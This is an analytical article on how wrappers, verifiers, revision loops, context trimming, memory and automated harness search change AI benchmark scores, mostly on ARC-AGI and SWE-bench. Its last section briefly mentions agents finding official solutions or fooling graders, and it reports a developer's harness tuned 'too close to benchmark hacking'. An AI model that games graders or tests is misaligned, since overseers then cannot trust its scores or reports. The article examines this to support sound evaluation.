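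Voting added 18 points on the harder set, a large gain for such a simple wrapper. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the voting score came from problems where it was usually wrong but its wrong answers were too scattered to outvote the right one. These models are small and old, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones, but the ceiling follows from how voting works and applies to any model.

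Voting is a poor fit for tasks like bug fixing, because two correct repairs can differ in every line. A wrapper can sometimes get around this by running the candidate programs and grouping those that produce the same output.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

A verifier can choose a rare right answer over a common wrong one, which voting can't. For many tasks, though, the available verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a wrapper draws answers until the verifier accepts one, up to a limit of ten. The model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then each draw has three possible outcomes:

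- a right answer that the verifier accepts, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- a wrong answer that it accepts, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- a rejection, with probability 0.59

The first accepted answer is correct with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. This is more than double the score of a single attempt, but 31 percentage points below pass@10. Raising the limit above ten draws hardly helps, because the verifier already accepts an answer within ten draws 99.5% of the time, and more draws don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct.

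The same calculation shows which improvements are worth making:

| One attempt is right | Verifier accepts right answers | Verifier accepts wrong answers | First accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 100% | 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 84% |

Cutting a verifier's false acceptances from 20% to 5% adds 23 points, while eliminating its false rejections adds only two. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate adds nothing, however many samples it checks. On a task where the model is rarely right, most of the answers that even a decent verifier accepts are wrong.

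Tasks in a real benchmark vary in difficulty, and this variation lowers this score too. On the mixed benchmark above, with p = 0.55 for half the tasks and 0.05 for the rest, the wrapper would score about 51% instead of 66%, although the model's average success rate is still 30%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that false acceptances limit accuracy however many answers are drawn. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose unit tests miss many bugs. They concluded that no amount of resampling would let a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a strong enough model. The best number of attempts was often below ten.

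That last finding depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Tasks that still have no accepted answer after many draws are mostly hard, and an answer accepted that late is likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues count such mistakes as a loss, as a company would if it had to withdraw a faulty repair. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so continuing to sample costs money but doesn't lower the score. A wrapper tuned on a benchmark may therefore sample far longer than would be sensible in practice.

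### Why stronger models and more judges can disappoint

The verifier's error rates also depend on the model it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, because stronger models also give fewer wrong answers. In the last row of the table, the verifier accepts twice as many wrong answers as in the first, but the result is still better. A builder who changes the base model therefore has to measure the verifier's errors again.

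Adding more judges seems like an obvious remedy. It works if they make different mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that m such judges are worth is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For nine judges this comes to about 2.2.

The same October paper found that adding judges can make results worse. Suppose a particular wrong answer is plausible enough that each judge accepts it 60% of the time. A majority of nine judges will accept it 73% of the time, even if they decide independently. Voting among judges amplifies their most likely verdict, just as voting among answers amplifies the model's most common answer. Using the same model as both generator and judge is especially risky, because it may well accept its own mistakes.

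Recent experiments still find large gaps between how often a pool contains a correct answer and how often the wrapper chooses one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compared pools of 8 and 16 candidate answers to hard geometry problems. The larger pool raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of answers chosen with a trained verifier only went from 37.87% to 37.99%. Switching to a larger generator raised pass@16 by 2.8 points, but the gain after selection was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

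### Revising an answer instead of drawing a new one

Unlike repeated sampling, a revision loop uses the result of a failed attempt to improve the next one. The model proposes an answer, the wrapper runs or checks it, and the model reads the result and tries again. The loop ends when the answer passes, when the model judges it good enough, or when the budget runs out. ARC Prize calls this a *refinement loop*. The aim is to raise p from one attempt to the next.

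ARC-AGI-2 suits revision loops well because each puzzle includes example inputs with their correct outputs. The model can write a program that transforms one grid into another instead of drawing the answer directly. The wrapper runs this program on the example inputs, compares the results with the known outputs and shows the model which cells are wrong. It can do this without the official answer to the test grid.

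But a program can fit every example and still be wrong. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a puzzle in which all three examples contain a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test grid has a yellow line instead, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red passes every check the wrapper can run and then fails the test. This is a false acceptance like those in the table, and further rounds can't fix it because the loop has already stopped.

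In some loops, the wrapper asks the model to criticise and improve its answer without any outside check. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older evidence on this method, which is mostly discouraging. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and that answers sometimes got worse with each revision. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) concluded that models have some ability to detect errors but often can't produce a valid correction.

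A review can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 70% of tasks right, and a review repairs 10% of the wrong answers but spoils 5% of the right ones. The repairs add 3 points and the damage removes 3.5, so the score falls by half a point. A loop with an outside check mostly avoids this damage because it leaves answers that pass unchanged.

Both of those studies predate models that reason at length before they reply, which do some self-criticism unprompted. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes Claude Opus 4.5 deciding in its reasoning to "verify the center point at row 9, column 15". On one puzzle from the first ARC-AGI set, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for much longer reasoning, used 138,000. The old results may therefore understate what current models can do alone. An extra "check your work" prompt might also add little now, since the model may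 have checked already.

### How much the feedback contributes

Qiu and colleagues tested how feedback affects scores on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% when it answered without correction. A loop that returned only the outcome of running each program, such as an error message, scored 43.3%. Their own loop, which also returned a detailed trace of the program's execution, scored 53.3%. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 34.0%, 49.2% and 56.7% under the same three conditions.

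They label the middle condition "self-correction", which could mislead a reader because the model still sees the results of running its code. The scores are evidence about how much detail to put in the feedback, and don't show what the model could do by criticising itself unaided.

The detailed trace comes from Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of logical rules. The wrapper records a tree of which rules produced which results. Unlike an error message that only reports a failure, the tree helps the model locate the bug, which must be in a rule whose inputs were correct but whose output was wrong.

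The full loop also ran eight solvers in parallel, with up to ten revisions each, and voted on the results, so part of its 22-point gain over plain Gemini 3 Pro probably comes from sampling and voting. The increase from 43.3% to 53.3% is better evidence that the traces help when combined with the search procedure that uses them.

The loop did little for models that started out weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off went from 3.8% to 5.0%, and Qwen3-Max from 0.8% to 2.5%. Qiu and colleagues then let Gemini 3 Pro write the first program and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise it. Gemini's first programs alone scored 20.8%, and Claude's revisions raised that to 33.3%. Claude could evidently improve a promising program, even though it could rarely write one itself. This suggests using a strong model for the first draft and perhaps a cheaper one for the revisions.

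Gains also shrank as the rounds went on. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work on code repair in which effectiveness likewise dropped quickly across successive attempts. A model that has misunderstood the puzzle tends to keep patching the same idea, so at some point it is better to use the next call to draw a new answer.

### Poetiq's result on ARC-AGI-2

The best-known revision loop comes from Poetiq, a startup that builds wrappers around other companies' models. In late 2025 its system scored 54% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize verified the result. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the cost as $30.57 per task. The previous best, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45% at $77.16 per task.

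Poetiq built the system on Gemini 3 Pro, however, so that model is the right baseline for measuring the wrapper's gain. According to ARC Prize (2025), Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The loop added 23 points and multiplied the cost by about 38. Claude Opus 4.5, the best ordinary commercial model at the time, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task without any loop. Poetiq's 54% looks very different depending on the baseline, and judging whether the 23 points were good value would require a cost-matched comparison.

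The Deep Think cost may be only an estimate. ARC Prize marks some leaderboard costs as provisional estimates, based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, for a model it planned to retest on release. That model could plausibly be Deep Think.

Poetiq published its code, so its method is unusually easy to follow. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes a program for the puzzle, and the system runs it, checks the output and has the model fix any errors. The configuration file from Poetiq (2025) allows up to ten rounds per solver and one, two or eight solvers in parallel. Eight solvers can therefore produce up to 80 programs for one puzzle. Each solver gets a different random seed, and the wrapper shuffles the order of the examples, which should make the solvers less likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

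The selection step combines a verifier with a vote. In the code Hale (2025) committed to the project, the wrapper first separates solvers whose programs reproduced every example from those that failed at least one. It then groups solvers that gave identical outputs for the test grids. Groups with a fully successful program come first, in order of size. Under the published settings, a solver that failed an example still adds a vote to one of these groups if its test outputs match. Groups without a successful program follow, ranked by votes and then by how closely their programs fit the examples.

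Finally, the wrapper lists one answer from each group before it repeats any group. ARC-AGI-2 accepts two attempts per test grid, so the official score is close to a pass@2. This ordering ensures that the second attempt is a different answer from the first.

It's unclear how much each part contributed to the 54%. The configuration file doesn't show which number of solvers produced the verified score. TechTalks reports that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average, but at $30.57 per task, each request would then have to cost more than $15. The reported request count presumably describes one of Poetiq's cheaper configurations. To measure what revision adds to sampling, researchers could give Gemini 3 Pro the same number of calls without feedback, keep the same filter and vote, and compare the scores.

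Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025), the guide to the code, explains how to rerun the Gemini 3 experiments on the public tasks. Those scores may be higher than the official one. At launch, Poetiq announced that its system had beaten the human average of 60% on public tasks, but ARC Prize later measured 54% on the semi-private ones. Poetiq's next result, 75% with GPT-5.2 at under $8 per task in December 2025, is also from the public set and may be high for the same reason. Reaching it required changes to the prompt and the code.

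### What happened when the models improved

An unwrapped model matched Poetiq's verified score within about six weeks. According to Imbue, a company that makes tools for coding agents, GPT-5.2 Pro led the ordinary models at the start of 2026 with 54.2%. By late February, a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, at $13.62 per task. In July, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% on the semi-private tasks with max reasoning effort, and 88.3% at High. Without a revision loop, Opus 5 at max effort scored 36 points more than Gemini 3 Pro had with one.

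The same thing had happened on the first version of the benchmark. Jeremy Berman led it in December 2024 with 53.6%, using a loop that evolved candidate programs. Two weeks later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 easily beat that score, he recalls in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*.

Loops may still work on better models. Imbue ran one loop, with the same prompts, on three models of very different strength. The loop keeps a population of programs for each puzzle, starting from one that returns the input grid unchanged. In each round it picks a parent, favouring programs with higher scores, and prompts the model to revise it in light of the errors. A quarter of the time it instead picks three parents and prompts the model to combine them. The loop stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score well enough.

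The results on the public tasks were:

| Model | Alone | With Imbue's loop | Cost per task with the loop | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

The strongest model gained the fewest points, which Imbue attributes to the little room left above 88%. But the last column, calculated from Imbue's scores, shows that the loop removed a quarter of Kimi's failures and more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. This fits the finding of Qiu and colleagues that a loop needs good first drafts. It also means that a strong model can make better use of the loop than a weak one even when it gains fewer points.

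Imbue's scoring rule accounts for programs that fit the examples by accident. Correctness on the examples makes up 90% of a program's score. Another 7% comes from a reasoning model that judges whether the program would also work on the test inputs, and 3% rewards simplicity, such as having fewer hard-coded colours. Imbue found that among programs that fit all the examples, the simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right. The two smaller weights matter mainly for choosing between programs that fit the examples equally well, which a pass-or-fail check can't do. The model's judgement can be wrong, and Imbue doesn't report what its benchmark score would be without it.

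Poetiq's solver and Imbue's scoring rule were both written for ARC puzzles. When a critic raised this about Poetiq's result, the company replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system that produces such solvers is general, and it has since claimed a gain on LiveCodeBench Pro. ARC Prize considers the loops it has seen specific to their domains, but thinks general versions are possible wherever a task supplies a usable feedback signal. Anyone moving a loop to a new benchmark would therefore do well to check for that signal first. ARC-AGI-2 provides it through the solved examples included with every task. On a benchmark without such examples, the builder has to write tests or train a judge, and then measure how often the tests or judge accept a wrong answer.

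## Changing the model's tools, memory and context

An agent that fixes a bug usually gets one run, and the grader marks the result. Its harness can still raise the score, because a run has dozens of steps and the harness affects all of them. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 61% of such tasks (0.99^50). If a better tool halves its error rate, it finishes about 78% (0.995^50). Real agents recover from many mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a small improvement at each step can add many points to pass@1.

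### How the model hands over its work

On SWE-bench and similar tests, the grader accepts only a patch, a text file listing the lines to remove and add. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) compared two adapters, the code that connects an agent to a benchmark, for OpenClaw, an agent for general computer work. The minimal adapter required the model to write the patch in its final reply, while the full adapter let the model edit the files and used a program to generate the patch from the changes. GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of 350 tasks with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

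Writing a patch by hand is error-prone, because a wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make the whole file unusable. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter, compared with less than 1.5% from the full one. Of the roughly 108 minimal-adapter patches that did apply, 67 (62%) were correct. If the rejected patches contained correct repairs at the same rate, fixing the format alone would have closed about 43 points of the 54-point gap. That estimate is probably too high, since short patches for easy bugs are more likely to apply. The rest of the gap could come from the full adapter's prompt and its preparation of the workspace.

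Zheng and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that OpenClaw needs an adapter, not as a test of the adapter's individual parts. Their comparison of five working agents, which scored between 60.9% and 73.4% with GLM 5.1, better indicates how much harness design affects scores. The differences may be smaller between mature products. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that swapping one production coding harness for another changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun.

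Edits made during a run can fail for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues list a change to the context format and tool definitions that raised coding scores about tenfold without changing the model. A score can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or below, so the model probably had trouble with the original format too. Before crediting a new harness with a gain this large, a builder should count how many of the baseline's answers and tool calls were valid.

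### Fewer tools, or a second agent to search

Every tool takes up room in the prompt and gives the model another chance to choose the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from Vercel, a web-hosting company, in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. These percentages could come from as few as five tasks, so the case is weak evidence on its own.

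There is better evidence that a harness with a single general tool can score well. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a harness whose only tool was a shell that runs commands. It scored 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4. In the same comparison, OpenAI's Codex scored 71.9% and the open-source harness OpenCode scored 47.2%. A shell can search, edit files and run tests, so the extra tools in a larger harness may mostly duplicate it.

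A search agent can also help by keeping dead ends out of the main agent's context. It explores the code in a separate context and returns only the relevant passages. Adding one such agent, WarpGrep, raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Builders also separate planning from execution, often by having a strong model write the plan and a cheaper one carry it out. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, suggests this as future work but reports no score for it. The harness in that post used one model throughout, with more reasoning effort for planning.

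### Shortening old tool output

Files, search results and test logs pile up in the context as an agent works. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested the effect of trimming them. Lewis compared two configurations of Yuj, Lewis's own harness, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, run locally with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Each configuration had one run per task, with a limit of 480 seconds.

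The control configuration kept the whole conversation in order and stopped when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window, even if the patch was incomplete. The treatment began to shorten old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubled. It used no model-written summaries, and the harness kept the full text outside the context.

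The treatment also included a detector, written in ordinary code, that looked for stalls such as a repeated failing command or repeated reading without an edit. When it found one, the harness told the model to change its approach. A few other safeguards corrected test commands, blocked forbidden commands and kept long setup output from filling the context. Lewis varied all the treatment's mechanisms together, so the results measure their combined effect.

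In one run on a Django bug, the model received a tool result of 683 lines (26,684 characters) at turn 5. At turn 32, the detector flagged that the model had repeated an earlier call without having changed any source code, and on the next turn the harness sent it an instruction to stop repeating itself. Shortening began at turn 60, when the harness cut the turn-5 result to 512 characters.

The table gives the number of complete solutions out of 169:

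| Model | Context window (tokens) | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.6 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| Devstral | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |

The gain depends heavily on the size of the window. At roughly four characters per token, the Django result alone would fill a third of a 20,480-token window. A few more results like it would end a control run before the model had edited anything. Lewis estimated that when a task's reading filled 71% of the window, half the control runs would end this way. The treatment raised that threshold by a factor of about two and a half.

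At 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, so there was little for the treatment to fix. The control produced 59 fewer solutions with the smallest window than with the largest, and the treatment recovered 29 of them. Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a builder with a very large window is unlikely to see a gain like the one from 43 to 72 unless the tasks are long enough to fill it.

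The control was also a weak baseline, because it stopped when the context window filled, whereas many harnesses compact or drop old text. Lewis checked that the untreated harness was otherwise ordinary. With GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks, its outcomes matched mini-SWE-agent's 87.6% of the time. But Lewis didn't compare the treatment with compaction, so the experiment can't show which works better.

Much of the gain came from letting runs continue. The treatment used 6,517 model turns and 80.7 million prompt tokens in total, compared with 3,280 turns and 37.8 million prompt tokens for the control.

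Shortening probably had more effect than the stall detector, because it acted in 140 of the 169 runs and the detector intervened in 31. But the harness also rewrote commands in 117 runs, and no test separated the three mechanisms. In small trials of 15 tasks each, no other schedule for shortening was clearly better. The chosen schedule gave six solutions at first and seven when rerun, while halving the permitted lengths gave five and doubling them gave four.

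The gain on Qwen3.6 is too large to be due to chance, since the model solved 34 tasks only with the treatment and five only with the control. Tuning is a bigger concern, because Lewis chose the settings during earlier development that included runs on the same families of benchmarks. The results on the other three models are somewhat reassuring because Lewis used the same settings without retuning, though Nemotron's gain of nine solutions is only borderline significant.

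The benefit also appeared on longer tasks. With a context window of 49,152 tokens, complete solutions rose from 31 to 72 on 316 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Lewis selected because they required a lot of reading. On FeatureBench, a test of adding features to software, complete solutions rose only from two to three out of 183, although the average share of target tests passed rose from 10.5% to 19.6%.

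### Notes and lessons

Shortening the context discards detail, so a harness often has to store important information elsewhere. One option is to retain the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3. A simpler one is to let the agent write notes to a file and read them later.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such notes help on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They used VISTA, a harness for visual games, and limited the agent to 2,000 actions. When the agent could update its memory, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3% to 59.3%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1% to 25.9%. Each score is the best the agent reached at any point in the run, so the scores aren't comparable with ARC Prize's official results.

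Other memories carry advice from earlier tasks into new ones. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a harness with a file of such lessons and a separate record called a ledger. With a nine-billion-parameter model, removing the lessons lowered the score by 0.049 on development tasks and by 0.076 on held-out tasks, which had played no part in building the harness. Removing the ledger and the controls that depend on it lowered the scores by 0.088 and 0.145 respectively. But the ledger without the lessons was no better than the bare model, so a builder who had tried it first on its own would probably have discarded it.

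### Checking the work before submission

Some models stop before they have finished the task. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop. Wang and Huang also ran a two-billion-parameter model in three other open harnesses. In 53 of 54 runs, the model stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least 90, and 31 runs scored zero.

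Mingbird checks the working directory before it accepts a task as complete. If a required file is missing, for example, it doesn't end the run. These checks don't need the official answer. Wang and Huang disabled five of the six interventions at this stage and compared the results with those of the full set on 18 held-out tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. The full set raised the score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text didn't close the gap, so the benefit came from enforcing the check, not just mentioning it.

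The effect seems to depend on the model. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removing a similar check from a four-billion-parameter model's harness didn't change its score on development tasks, but lowered its score on held-out tasks by 0.077. The share of held-out tasks on which the model delivered any result fell from 88% to 73%. With the nine-billion-parameter model, removing the check changed the development score by no more than noise. Stronger models may be less likely to stop without delivering a result, though they can still submit untested work.

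### LangChain's 13.7 points

A post by Trivedy of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes how the company raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. The agent used GPT-5.2-Codex, and its most common failure was to write a solution, reread its own code, decide that it looked fine and stop.

The new prompt had instructions to plan, build, test against the original request and fix what failed. When the agent tried to finish, the harness reminded it to check its work. Trivedy also had the harness list the directories and available tools at the start, and warn the agent as time ran out. In some runs the agent had tried more than ten small variations on the same broken idea, so the harness also counted edits to each file and suggested a change of approach after too many.

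This baseline was a working agent just outside the top 30 on the leaderboard, unlike the minimal OpenClaw adapter, which was broken. The 13.7-point gain, about 12 of the 89 tasks, has several possible causes, and reasoning effort may be a large one. At the highest setting, xhigh, the agent kept running out of time and scored 53.9%. At the next setting down, it scored 63.6%. The final 66.5% came from using xhigh for planning and checking, and the lower setting in between.

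Trivedy doesn't give the effort setting behind the original 52.8%. If it was xhigh, the other changes added only about a point at that setting, and most of the gain came from spending less time on reasoning. If it was lower, the prompt and the checks account for more of the gain. Rerunning the old harness at the same effort setting as the new one would show which is true. Trivedy also used failures on the benchmark's own tasks to decide what to change, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

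None of these studies shows a clear gain from loop detection alone. Wang and Huang built ten probe tasks to trigger particular mechanisms in their harness. Two mechanisms changed the agent's behaviour without a detectable change in score, three never triggered, and one removed information it should have protected. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* also found that removing four hard blocks from the larger model's harness made no measurable difference. Trivedy expects guardrails such as loop detection to become unnecessary as models improve.

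### Letting a program search for the harness

LangChain's method was to run the agent, read its traces (step-by-step records of its runs), change the harness and run it again. A program can do the same with little or no human help. A typical search has these steps:

1. Run the current harness on a set of development tasks, and save the scores and traces.
2. Have a model read the traces and identify why runs failed.
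3. Have a model edit the harness's code, tools or prompts in response.
4. Run the edited harness on the tasks again.
5. Keep the edits that helped, undo those that didn't, and repeat.

At the end, the program returns the version with the highest average score. For a harness h that makes m runs on each of n tasks, that average is

R̄(h) = (1 / nm) Σ_i Σ_j R_ij

where R_ij is 1 if run j solved task i and 0 otherwise. The goal is a harness that does well on tasks in general, but the search only sees these n tasks. It can end up favouring edits that suit them in particular. The best of several noisy averages also tends to be too high, even if every version is equally good.

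An early form of this idea is Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Hu, Lu and Clune (2024). ADAS keeps an archive of scored agents and modifies them to create new ones. It is hard to tell from a score why a candidate failed, so later systems make more use of traces.

One of these is Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues (2026). *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes it as letting a coding agent open files containing the source code, scores and traces of earlier candidates before it writes the next one. The agent that edits the harness may be stronger than the model inside it. On a text-classification task, the harness Meta-Harness found was more accurate on average than several hand-written and automated alternatives, and used less context. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 76.4% for Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2 but give no baseline, so the size of the gain can't be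 determined from that score alone.

Lin and colleagues' system, AHE, stores each part of the harness in separate files, so the program can undo one edit without disturbing the rest. For each edit, the editing model records which failure the edit addresses, which tasks it should fix and which it might break. The next round of runs tests these predictions, and the program reverts edits that didn't work. The editing model can't change the grader, switch to another base model or raise the reasoning effort.

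The editing model was much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break. About 34% of the tasks it predicted would improve did so, compared with 6.5% for random guesses, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks that an edit broke. The program therefore still has to rerun the whole set after each round.

AHE used GPT-5.4 in every role and started from the single-shell harness. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and added 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2, or about six and a half tasks. Lin and colleagues then added each evolved part separately to the starting harness. Middleware here means code that runs before or after the model's calls, such as a final check.

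| Evolved part added | Score | Tasks solved, of 89 | Score on the 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 62 | 51.7% |
| Memory | 75.3% | 67 | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 65 | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 64 | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 60 | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 68.5 | 53.3% |

The memory holds only 12 lessons about unusual cases, yet it accounts for the largest single gain. Lin and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from memory, tools and middleware, and not from the prompt. That seems too firm for tools and middleware, since a difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance.

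The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts prompt the agent to recheck its work, so together they waste turns on long tasks. This explanation fits the last column, where memory alone did better than the full harness.

### What carried over to other models and tasks

Lin and colleagues also ran other models in the finished AHE harness without changing it. On the same 89 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at each of two other effort settings. At least some of what the search found was therefore useful to models other than the one used in the search. But AHE had developed the harness on these same tasks, so the harness's lessons and tools could have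 helped any model with them.

The gain almost vanished on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where AHE scored 75.6% and the starting harness scored 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. But AHE used 12% fewer tokens, which could justify the new harness even without a higher score.

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test within Terminal-Bench. They let AHE search on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version and kept 34 for the final comparison. The starting harness and the evolved one both averaged 63.2% across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In their other Terminal-Bench experiments, sampling several answers did better than evolving the harness.

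The retest used a weaker version of AHE. Wang and colleagues switched off the component that collects ideas from public coding agents, because it could import solutions already fitted to the benchmark. They also ran each task once per round instead of at least twice, and allowed five rounds instead of ten. A longer search with more runs might have found changes that transferred. Still, the original 7.3-point gain is weak evidence of a generally better harness, because Lin and colleagues measured it on the same tasks they used for the search.

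Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. They found much larger gains on games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 scored 59.3% when it could revise only VISTA's memory during each game, and 77.5% when it could also revise the tools and skills. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 25.9% to 38.2%.

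The agents wrote small programs to compare frames and record routes. On one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8% with the fixed harness to 100% with the one it revised. The agents adapted the harness to one game at a time, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a finished harness would help on another game.

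## Keeping the benchmark's answers out of the wrapper and its runs

Even when the baseline is correct, a wrapper can raise the score without making the agent any better at new tasks. The builder may have tried many versions on the graded tasks and kept the one that happened to suit those tasks. Or the agent may have found the official solution during the run, or fooled the grader, and the harness counted this as a success.

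### Choosing the best of twenty versions

Suppose a builder tries 20 versions of a harness on 100 tasks, and none of the changes has any effect, so every version has a 70% chance of solving each task. Most of the scores will fall between 65% and 75%, but the best of the 20 will be about 78% on average. A builder who compares that score with a baseline of 70% will report a gain of about eight points that is entirely due to chance.

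Real tasks are less random, because a model always solves many of them and always fails others. If only 20 of the 100 tasks are uncertain, each with an even chance of being solved, the best version still averages about 74%, a false gain of four points.

Rerunning the winning version removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't expose edits that work only on these tasks. For example, a note about installing one awkward library will raise the score in every rerun of the task that needs that library.

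Separate development tasks deal with both problems. The builder compares versions only on the development tasks, picks one, and runs it once on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over, and the note about the library helps only if a new task needs that library. This works properly only once, because a builder who sees a poor result, changes the harness and tests it again has begun selecting on the held-out tasks too.

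SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories, so if the builder splits them at random, the same repositories end up on both sides. Advice about running one project's tests would then look like a general improvement. Splitting the tasks by repository avoids this.

In *Sol loves to cheat*, the developer jumploops (2026) gives an unusually frank account of tuning on graded tasks. The harness had a supervisor agent that delegated design and coding to workers running in Codex. jumploops started with Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that plain Codex with GPT-5.5 had failed, and saw improvement. Some improvement was to be expected with any harness, because tasks picked for having failed once will sometimes succeed on a second try.

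The new harness scored 89.9% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 83.8% for GPT-5.5. But when jumploops ran plain Codex three times, it scored 88.8%. This reduced the harness's gain from six points to one task out of 89, with some tasks improved and others worse.

Later work with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how knowledge of the tests can enter a harness without anyone copying an answer. On one programming task, Sol kept writing a function that took one input, when a more general solution would take two. jumploops tried telling the model to accept the broadest interface it could. A graded task prompted this instruction, even though it looks like ordinary engineering advice. The harness eventually reached 94%, by a path jumploops calls "way too close to benchmark hacking".

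### Three public games, then the rest

To test whether harnesses carry over to new tasks, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize then ran those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to see. The results were at the extremes. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses, but on BP35 it scored 0% either way.

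ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids and use the action format, since the right harness raised its score from zero to nearly full marks. It also concluded that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, so engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards general intelligence.

The second conclusion seems too strong for this example. TR87 isn't one of the three games the researchers built the wrapper for, so the 97.1% is a success on a new game. The two results are better evidence of erratic transfer than of no transfer. The average over the 22 other public games would be more informative than either result.

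ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human play. Replaying moves takes no reasoning, so a high score on the public games doesn't by itself prove that a system reasoned.

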